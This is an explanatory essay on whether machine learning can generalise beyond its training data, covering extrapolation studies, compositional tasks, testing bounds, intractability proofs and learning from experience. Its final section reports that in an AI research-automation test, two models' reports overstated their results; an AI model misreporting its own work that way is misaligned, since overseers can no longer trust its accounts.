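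Barman and colleagues connect this to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Their sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that agrees with addition below 57 and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. No finite record of sums rules out every rule of this kind. This is premise 2 of the argument from high dimension, applied to a problem with only two input numbers, and it holds for people as much as for networks. The puzzle explains why examples alone do not force a model to continue correctly, but it does not predict that a model will continue wrongly. The evidence for that comes from the measurements.

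The collapse looks like the one that Kimuya and colleagues predicted beyond their "Novelty Horizon", but here the boundary is a number of digits, which a researcher can set before seeing the results.

Networks can also do poorly on inputs that lie between their training examples. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with one digit left out, then tested them on that digit. The models had the most difficulty when the missing digit was 0, 7 or 1, and the least when it was 4 or 5. Of the three hardest, only 0 lies outside the range of the remaining digits.

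Models do better if they can write out intermediate steps, because the steps break an unfamiliar calculation into many familiar ones. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did very well on addition with or without lengthy reasoning, but badly on multiplication and division without it. Reasoning models did much better, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a single calculation.

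### New combinations of familiar parts

Whether this works for combinations in general depends on the training. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) trained models on operations such as reversing a sequence, rotating it or removing its duplicates. The training data included some multi-step tasks, but one operation appeared only by itself. Models that wrote out each step achieved high accuracy on nine-step tasks that included this operation. Models that had to give the answer directly did poorly, whichever operation the researchers had kept out of the multi-step training tasks. Models trained only on single steps, without short chains, got worse as the tasks grew longer.

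Adding familiar parts to a task can lower accuracy by more than independent failures on each part would explain. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) built web tasks out of ten basic modules, with 100 tasks for each size from three modules to eight. Between three modules and eight, the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 85 to 19 per cent, and that of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, fell from 97 to 46 per cent. If modules failed independently, the three-module results would imply about 65 and 92 per cent at eight modules, so the modules must interfere with one another when they share a page. The paper's proposed method raised the rates at eight modules to 61 and 88 per cent, close to the figures for independent failures.

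No theory yet establishes when training on parts is enough for a network to succeed on unseen combinations of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reviews mixed results from earlier work. In some settings, more data and larger models lead to success if the training data cover enough of the possible combinations. In others, coverage alone is not sufficient.

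Some new problems require something other than a combination of learned methods, so *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, tests two cases separately. In the first, a problem requires two known strategies together, such as finding a greatest common divisor and finding the roots of a polynomial. In the second, a problem requires replacing the familiar approach of counting cases with a different idea, such as working backwards.

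### How much the training data leave open

The failures described so far involve three kinds of distance from the training data: inputs can lie further along a ray, have more digits, or have more parts. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of extrapolation uncertainty that could cover all three. Two models in a class may make identical predictions on all the training inputs but disagree on other inputs. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest disagreement between any two such models on any input within δ of the training inputs. For text, the distance can be the number of words that differ.

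In the weather-station example, temperature varied by at most one degree over ten kilometres, so two functions that match the reports can differ by 0.2 degrees one kilometre from a station and by 2 degrees ten kilometres away. For affine functions the uncertainty is zero at every distance, and for arbitrary functions it is unlimited even one metre from a station. This definition depends on the distance from the examples and on what the model class rules out, not on the hull.

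Low uncertainty does not mean that predictions are right. A class containing only one model has no uncertainty, however bad that model is.

Cen and colleagues propose reducing the uncertainty by randomly altering the text before the model predicts the next word, both in training and in use. This may turn unfamiliar text into something closer to the training data. One version replaces each word with a random one with probability β, which gives a bound on the uncertainty of 2(1 − β)δ, where δ is the number of words by which the text differs from the training data. Since the uncertainty can never exceed 1 on their scale, the bound is informative only if (1 − β)δ is below one half. The guarantee therefore requires replacing more than half of all words when the text differs from the training data by one word, and more than 95 per cent when it differs by ten.

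The experiments used milder changes. In a simulation, Cen and colleagues generated text from a random table of next-word probabilities and measured the error for words that never appeared as a preceding word in training. Altering the text reduced this error, especially with a large vocabulary. But they drew each row of the table independently, so the training data contained no information about the rows for those words. The improvement can only have come from a more cautious default guess, similar to the constant guess that Kang and colleagues' networks drifted towards.

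The method improved results on real text, but distribution shift had a much larger effect. Cen and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on a small set of Wikipedia articles and scored how closely its output resembled human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. With standard training, it scored 0.83 on similar articles, 0.44 on general web text and 0.11 on creative writing from Reddit. When trained on altered text, it scored 0.90, 0.56 and 0.13.

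Models would be more useful if they could at least report where the data leave the answer open. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere, without writing out their reasoning. They compared each model's uncertainty with how widely the curves that fit the points differed at each position. With a neutral prompt, the two were often weakly or even negatively correlated. Warning the models that the points did not determine a unique function improved the match when they answered for one position at a time, but much less when they answered for all positions at once. Additional points can only reduce the number of curves that fit, yet the models' confidence first fell and then recovered as points were added. The study tested GPT-4o and other models that are no longer the newest.

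### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model can also fail on ordinary-looking questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate the chance that it would get a whole family right on 16 tries, four for each variant.

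The last column shows what that chance would be if every try had the same independent chance of failure.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The first and last models differ by under seven points on one try, but by 29 points when they have to be right every time. All four still do much better than the last column, because their failures cluster on particular questions. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra again rarely helps with the questions it gets wrong. Allowing it four attempts at each question instead of one raised its success rate only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent.

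Questions that look equally easy to a person may differ in difficulty for a model. In one family of four spatial reasoning variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. In another 8 per cent, the model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after Kelly and colleagues changed its key condition. Such a riddle is very close to the training data, and this closeness misleads the model. The kernel classifier that learned parity made the same kind of mistake when it copied the label of a string one digit away.

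Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it, so the failure rates do not describe easy questions in general. The questions were not trivial for people either. Without a calculator, people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is below the single-try score of the best models.

### What a test can certify

Testing can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate, even if the model fails unpredictably on inputs that look easy. Suppose a fixed model fails on an unknown fraction p of the inputs it will meet. The chance that it passes n tests, each drawn independently from those inputs, is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and it is smaller for any larger p. After 1,000 tests without a failure, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that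 the model fails on at most 0.3 per cent of such inputs.

This calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions, just as the number of dimensions did not matter for estimating a function's mean from random samples. Three thousand tests give the same assurance for inputs with two coordinates as for photographs with 150,528 coordinates.

This bound applies only if the model is fixed before testing. If a developer tries 1,000 versions and picks one that passes every test, the chance that some bad version passed by luck is up to 1,000 times higher. The bound then rises from 3/n to about 10/n, which still doesn't depend on dimension.

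The tests must also be independent draws. Six answers to the same question are not six independent tests, and close variants of a question are not fully independent either. A perfect score on all 136 of Kelly and colleagues' families would show only that a model fails on at most about 2.2 per cent of families written and selected in the same way.

The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs, and in high dimensions a small shift in that distribution can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose each input has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time in testing and 60 per cent of the time in use. A model that fails exactly when at least 68 features are present would fail on about one test input in 5,000, so it would very likely pass 500 tests. In use it would fail on about 6 per cent of inputs, 300 times as often.

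With a single feature, the same change could raise the failure rate by at most a factor of 1.2. Each feature has barely changed, but a hundred such changes together make some rare combinations common. The number of dimensions therefore affects testing when the inputs in use differ from the test inputs. A developer who can collect inputs from the new setting can test again on those. If 3,000 of them produced no failures, the bound on the failure rate there would fall to 0.1 per cent, in any number of dimensions.

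## Does the argument show that learning from data alone cannot succeed?

According to the argument from high dimension, data alone are not enough to determine the answers for new inputs in real tasks. Whether this is true depends on what "alone" means. It might rule out any preference among functions, so that the learner has nothing but its examples. It might rule out only knowledge of the particular task, which still allows a general-purpose network and a general-purpose way of training it. Or it might mean that the learner receives a fixed set of examples and cannot experiment or check its answers. People who disagree about learning from data often have different meanings in mind.

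### No inductive bias at all

Suppose an input consists of 20 yes-or-no measurements, so there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct label for all but one. Two functions fit everything it has seen, and they differ only on the last input. Without some preference between functions, the learner has no reason to choose either. More generally, by the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners are equally accurate on inputs they have not seen when averaged over every possible labelling. With two labels, that accuracy is 50 per cent.

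So the conclusion is true of a learner with no inductive bias, but it doesn't depend on the premises about high dimension. In this example, the data cover nearly the whole space but still don't determine the answer for the last input. High dimension only raises the number of unseen inputs.

Nobody can build such a learner anyway, because any program that gives an answer for the last input favours one function over the other. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, adds that the theorem allows a good learner to exist for any particular function that a computer can calculate.

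### A general-purpose learner with no knowledge of the task

In the early 1990s, many researchers hoped that neural networks would learn to recognise speech and objects from raw data. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that this would take far too many examples.

A learner's variance at a given input measures how much its prediction there would vary across fresh training sets of the same size. Its bias, in the statistical sense, is the gap between its average prediction over those training sets and the true value. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. If the labels contain random errors with a variance of 1, copying the nearest neighbour's label has a variance of about 1. Averaging the 25 nearest labels cuts this to 0.04, but in high dimension those neighbours may be far away and have different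 true values, which adds bias.

More data would reduce both bias and variance, and Geman and colleagues accept that a general-purpose method can learn anything with unlimited data. But for a task such as reading every legible kind of handwriting, they thought a large enough training set "exists only in theory", so designers would have to "prewire the important generalizations".

Geman and colleagues supported this with an experiment on handwritten digits, each stored as 16 by 16 black or white pixels. A nearest-neighbour method that measured distance by counting differing pixels did about as well as a neural network. They then changed only the distance measure, to one based on how much one digit has to be deformed to match another, so that moving a digit sideways adds nothing to the distance. With the same examples, the method became significantly more accurate.

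They did not think general-purpose methods were useless. At General Motors, one such method had analysed 470 engine-part castings, each described by 80 variables of the casting process, and found settings that cut the scrap rate by more than 75 per cent. The 470 castings covered very little of the 80-dimensional space, but the engineers only needed to find a region where castings succeed.

The argument is wrong to treat all general-purpose methods as alike. Because they all reach the right answer with unlimited data, Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect a network's adjustable neurons to do much better than fixed Gaussian bumps. But these methods can need very different amounts of data to get close to that answer. In the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates and one relevant direction, a learner that assumed a single direction mattered, and estimated that direction from the data,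 did far better than a rotation-invariant kernel, even though the kernel had ten times as many examples.

Deep networks also favour some functions over others without being explicitly designed to. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in which networks with millions of adjustable numbers could fit completely random labels perfectly. The same kind of network, trained on real labels, did well on new images. Because the networks could represent almost any labelling of the training images, a limit on what they could represent cannot explain why they found a function that worked on new ones. The tendency to find such functions probably comes in large part from how the training procedure searches, and it helps only because real labels have structure.

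Geman and colleagues were right that some built-in structure helps. Guerzhoy notes that the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet were convolutional, and so had strong and well-chosen inductive biases. But convolution assumes only that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. It includes no information about categories such as cats or lorries, whereas Geman and colleagues thought designers would have to build in much of the categorisation itself.

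Designers bring in knowledge of the task when they keep the architectures that work on it, but this knowledge can also come from data. Testing 1,000 network designs on the same 10,000 held-out images measures every design's error rate to within 2.3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, however many dimensions the images have. Designers can therefore use examples to choose a good design from a list, though people still have to write the list.

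Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on learning by trial and error, thinks people should build as little of their own knowledge as possible into learning systems. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises his 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argues that the biggest advances in AI have come from machines with massive computing power and minimal built-in knowledge, while efforts to write human intuition into algorithms have eventually fallen behind. Sutton accepts in the essay that modern networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, so he was not defending learners with no inductive bias.

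This generalisation from history describes what happens as computing power and data grow. When data are scarce, built-in structure can matter a great deal. In Khorasani and colleagues' tests, a small convolutional network improved greatly over a range of dataset sizes where a vision transformer, which has less built-in knowledge of images, barely improved.

Gary Marcus thinks that networks lack symbolic machinery, meaning explicit variables and rules that operate on them. The network that learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones illustrates this. A rule that returns x for any x works for every number. But the last binary digit was always 0 in training, so "copy it" and "always answer 0" fit that digit equally well.

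Marcus's example shows that the network lacked the right inductive bias, but that bias does not have to be symbolic. If the designer makes the network apply the same weights to every digit, much as a convolutional network does at every position in an image, the network can learn how to copy a digit from the other positions, where it saw both 0s and 1s. It will then copy the last digit correctly too.

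In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic knowledge and reasoning. A 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argues that the industry is already building them, because language models now use ordinary programs such as code interpreters. This is a fair description of current systems, but a code interpreter is as general-purpose as a network and supplies no knowledge of any particular task.

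### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

Some critics go further and argue that no learner could acquire human-like behaviour in a feasible time, whatever its biases. The best-known version of this argument is a proof in van Rooij, Guest and colleagues' *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). The four-step proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

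1. Human behaviour can be treated as a distribution of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Some program of limited length reproduces this behaviour well enough.
2. To build human-like AI by machine learning, Dr Ingenia has to find such a program from samples of the distribution. The program only has to choose a human-like response slightly more often than chance.
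3. No fast method can solve a certain problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. Any fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

Therefore no fast method can build human-like AI by learning. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of a situation's description.

The assumptions are meant to make the engineer's task easier than the real one. The data contain no errors, and the method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible even under these assumptions, it must be at least as hard in practice.

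In Perfect-vs-Chance, the data are random strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so it has no fast solution unless every problem in NP has one. Few experts believe that every problem in NP has a fast solution, but nobody has ruled it out.

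Step 4 gives Dr Ingenia's method the labelled strings in place of human behaviour. The method produces a program, which is then tested for accuracy on fresh strings. If, after enough repetitions, any of the programs is clearly more accurate than random guessing, a perfect program must exist. If none is, the labels are almost certainly unpredictable. A fast method for imitating people would therefore solve a problem that has no fast solution.

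Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects to this last step. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method that learns to imitate people might fail on those strings, and then there is no contradiction. According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix closes this gap by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof is then valid, but it applies to a machine that can learn anything a fast program can compute. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, no such machine is feasible.

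Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no facts about people. The same steps, applied to the labels of ImageNet photographs instead of human behaviour, would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, yet machines have done so for years. The steps would even show that no machine can learn to separate dark images from bright ones, although it only has to average the pixels.

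The same gap exists between the worst-case bounds on sample complexity and natural tasks. For every learner there is some Lipschitz function that it cannot learn from a feasible number of examples, and for every fast learner there is some distribution that it cannot learn, even though a short program would predict it. Neither result shows that photographs or people are among these hard cases, which would be necessary to draw a conclusion about them.

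Worst-case bounds on smooth functions concern the number of examples, while van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns computing time. If a program of a million bits predicts human behaviour perfectly, about 70 million random examples are enough data to approximate it. With 95 per cent confidence, any program of that length that fits them all will be wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of new situations, however many dimensions a situation has. The difficulty is finding a program that fits, as it was for parity on an unknown subset of bits.

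Supporters of the proof could reply that human behaviour includes hard cases, because people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy answers that the data would then include their written working, which could make learning much easier. Some human behaviour is certainly unpredictable. For example, if someone encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message, no learner can predict the result. But no other person could either, so predicting it is an odd requirement for human-like AI.

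Children also provide evidence that human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution, since no child could learn one. Geman and colleagues note that children often remember a new word after hearing it once or twice, and attribute this speed to biases that evolution has put into the brain. A suitable inductive bias for learning human behaviour therefore exists. Guerzhoy treats inductive bias as an obstacle to repairing the proof rather than as its mistake, and accepts that engineers may never find a bias that works for machines, though nobody has proved that they can't.

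Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to existing systems. They say that any AI built in practice must fail even the proof's low standard, and call such systems "decoys". That is hard to believe for text, where the situation is the beginning of a passage and the behaviour is its next word. A word drawn at random from a dictionary is seldom a plausible continuation, while the word a language model produces nearly always is, so the model beats chance by a wide margin. The theorem concerns how the time needed grows as situations become longer, so this example does not refute it. But for the same reason, the theorem cannot show that a particular system fails on situations of a particular length.

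Van Rooij and colleagues have not softened their conclusion since. In June 2026, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* still treated the result as settled and predicted that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI.

### Learning without acting or checking

Most of the learners discussed so far receive a fixed set of examples, but a learner that chooses its own sometimes needs far fewer. Suppose a machine fails above some unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and the learner has to locate that threshold to within 0.001. If it tests settings at random, it needs about 2,000 tests before the nearest ones on either side of the threshold are typically within 0.001 of each other. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs ten.

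Choosing which points to sample does not help with an arbitrary Lipschitz function, because the function can still have a bump in any cell the learner has not sampled. A learner that experiments therefore needs structure in the task as much as a passive learner does, and the argument from high dimension is no special reason to prefer experimenting.

The better reason to experiment is that more data of the same kind cannot settle some questions, whatever the dimension. A long record of barometer readings and storms shows that a falling needle precedes bad weather, but it is also consistent with the needle causing the storm. More years of the same record will not settle whether it does, but moving the needle by hand will. Dominitz and Manski's unanswered income questions are a similar case, since they also call for a different kind of data. A model trained on text can learn the results of experiments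 that people have described, but not of those that nobody has done.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes a similar case with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI trained to imitate people is unlikely to surpass them in many important fields. They say that the best human data will soon run out, and that human data doesn't contain new theorems or scientific discoveries. They also object to training a system on human judges' opinions of its proposals, because the system can't then discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. They would rather use measured outcomes, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

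Silver and Sutton illustrate the danger of learning only from human thought by imagining an agent trained on what people believed at different times. It might explain a physical problem by spirits if trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, or by Newton's mechanics if trained on those of 300 years ago. In their view, people had to test their ideas against the world to progress from one way of thinking to the next.

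Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with the proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

A system with a reliable checker does not have to be right most of the time. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, 30,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of including a correct one, which the checker will identify. Checking parts separately helps even more. Suppose a proof consists of 100 lemmas (smaller results that together give the theorem) and the system proves each correctly half the time. The chance of getting all 100 right in one go is about 10^-30, but if the checker tests each lemma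 separately, the system needs about 200 attempts on average. Someone or something still has to choose useful lemmas, because a checker can only confirm that a proof is valid, not that a lemma is worth proving.

A search for one proof, like the search for good casting settings at General Motors, can succeed without the system being accurate over the whole space of problems. The argument from high dimension has less force here because it concerns learners that have to answer correctly for new inputs in general.

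Silver and Sutton do not claim that experience can replace human data entirely. They acknowledge that earlier systems, which learned by trial and error in games and simulations, never carried over to the open-ended problems of the real world, and that training on human text brought the breadth those systems lacked. Sutton later said at a talk in Singapore, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), that a truly intelligent AI would need data that come from experience and are not static. Silver has since started a company whose goal, according to the blog post *Learning from experience* (2026), is a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge by itself.

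Yann LeCun, a co-author of Balestriero and colleagues' paper on convex hulls, thinks machines can learn much about the world by watching it, as infants seem to. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes that they learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what their own actions would change, and use it to plan. The model would predict a simplified description of the future instead of every pixel. A camera pointed at a tree in the wind records thousands of unpredictable leaf movements, and leaving them out makes the prediction problem much smaller. The design builds in the general assumption that some details can be ignored, but the machine learns from data which ones to drop.

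### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a failed invention

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed five days after the first, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version by computer as well (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

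This is hard to describe as blending known examples. Nobody had proved the hypothesis, so the training data contained no proof of it, and an average of other proofs would not be a valid argument. Even on Chollet's view, in which networks interpolate along a learned curved surface, it is unclear what the neighbouring examples would be. Examples also could not have covered the possibilities, since even two plausible choices on each of the 76,000 lines would allow about 10^22,878 texts. However, each step follows familiar rules, so the proof does combine known parts, as a new calculation combines known operations, and such combinations can go far beyond the examples.

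The result counts against the belief that designers must build in the important knowledge of each task, because Claude is a general-purpose model and nobody built the theory of prime numbers into its architecture. The result is weaker evidence about van Rooij and colleagues' claim, because a system can prove theorems without behaving like a person.

The proof also does not show that passive examples are enough. Claude was trained in reasoning as well as in predicting text, could test its work with a proof checker, and had an expert's help. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Silver and Sutton's prediction that systems would find new theorems with the help of such checking looks right so far. But their claim that new theorems lie beyond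 human data needs qualifying, because the axioms of mathematics, which are in many textbooks, already implied the Riemann hypothesis. The data settled the answer, but a way to find the proof was missing. The success is therefore evidence about search, and much weaker evidence about questions that the data leave open.

Whether a new way of training a neural network works is, at least in practice, a question of the second kind, because researchers have to run it to find out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated their results.

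These models could run experiments, so passive learning cannot explain their failure. One likely difference from mathematics is the quality of the feedback. Lean accepts or rejects a proof without error, while an experiment on a training method gives a noisy number. If accuracy varies by half a percentage point between runs, and a new method improves it by half a point, it takes about 16 training runs, eight with each method, to distinguish the improvement from luck. Testing each idea therefore takes a lot of compute, and a system that misjudges its own results, as these two did, will pursue the wrong ideas.

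The test covered one human method and two models that their developers have since replaced, so it gives little idea of what newer systems could do. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task. But these models had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores cannot show whether they could have invented it.
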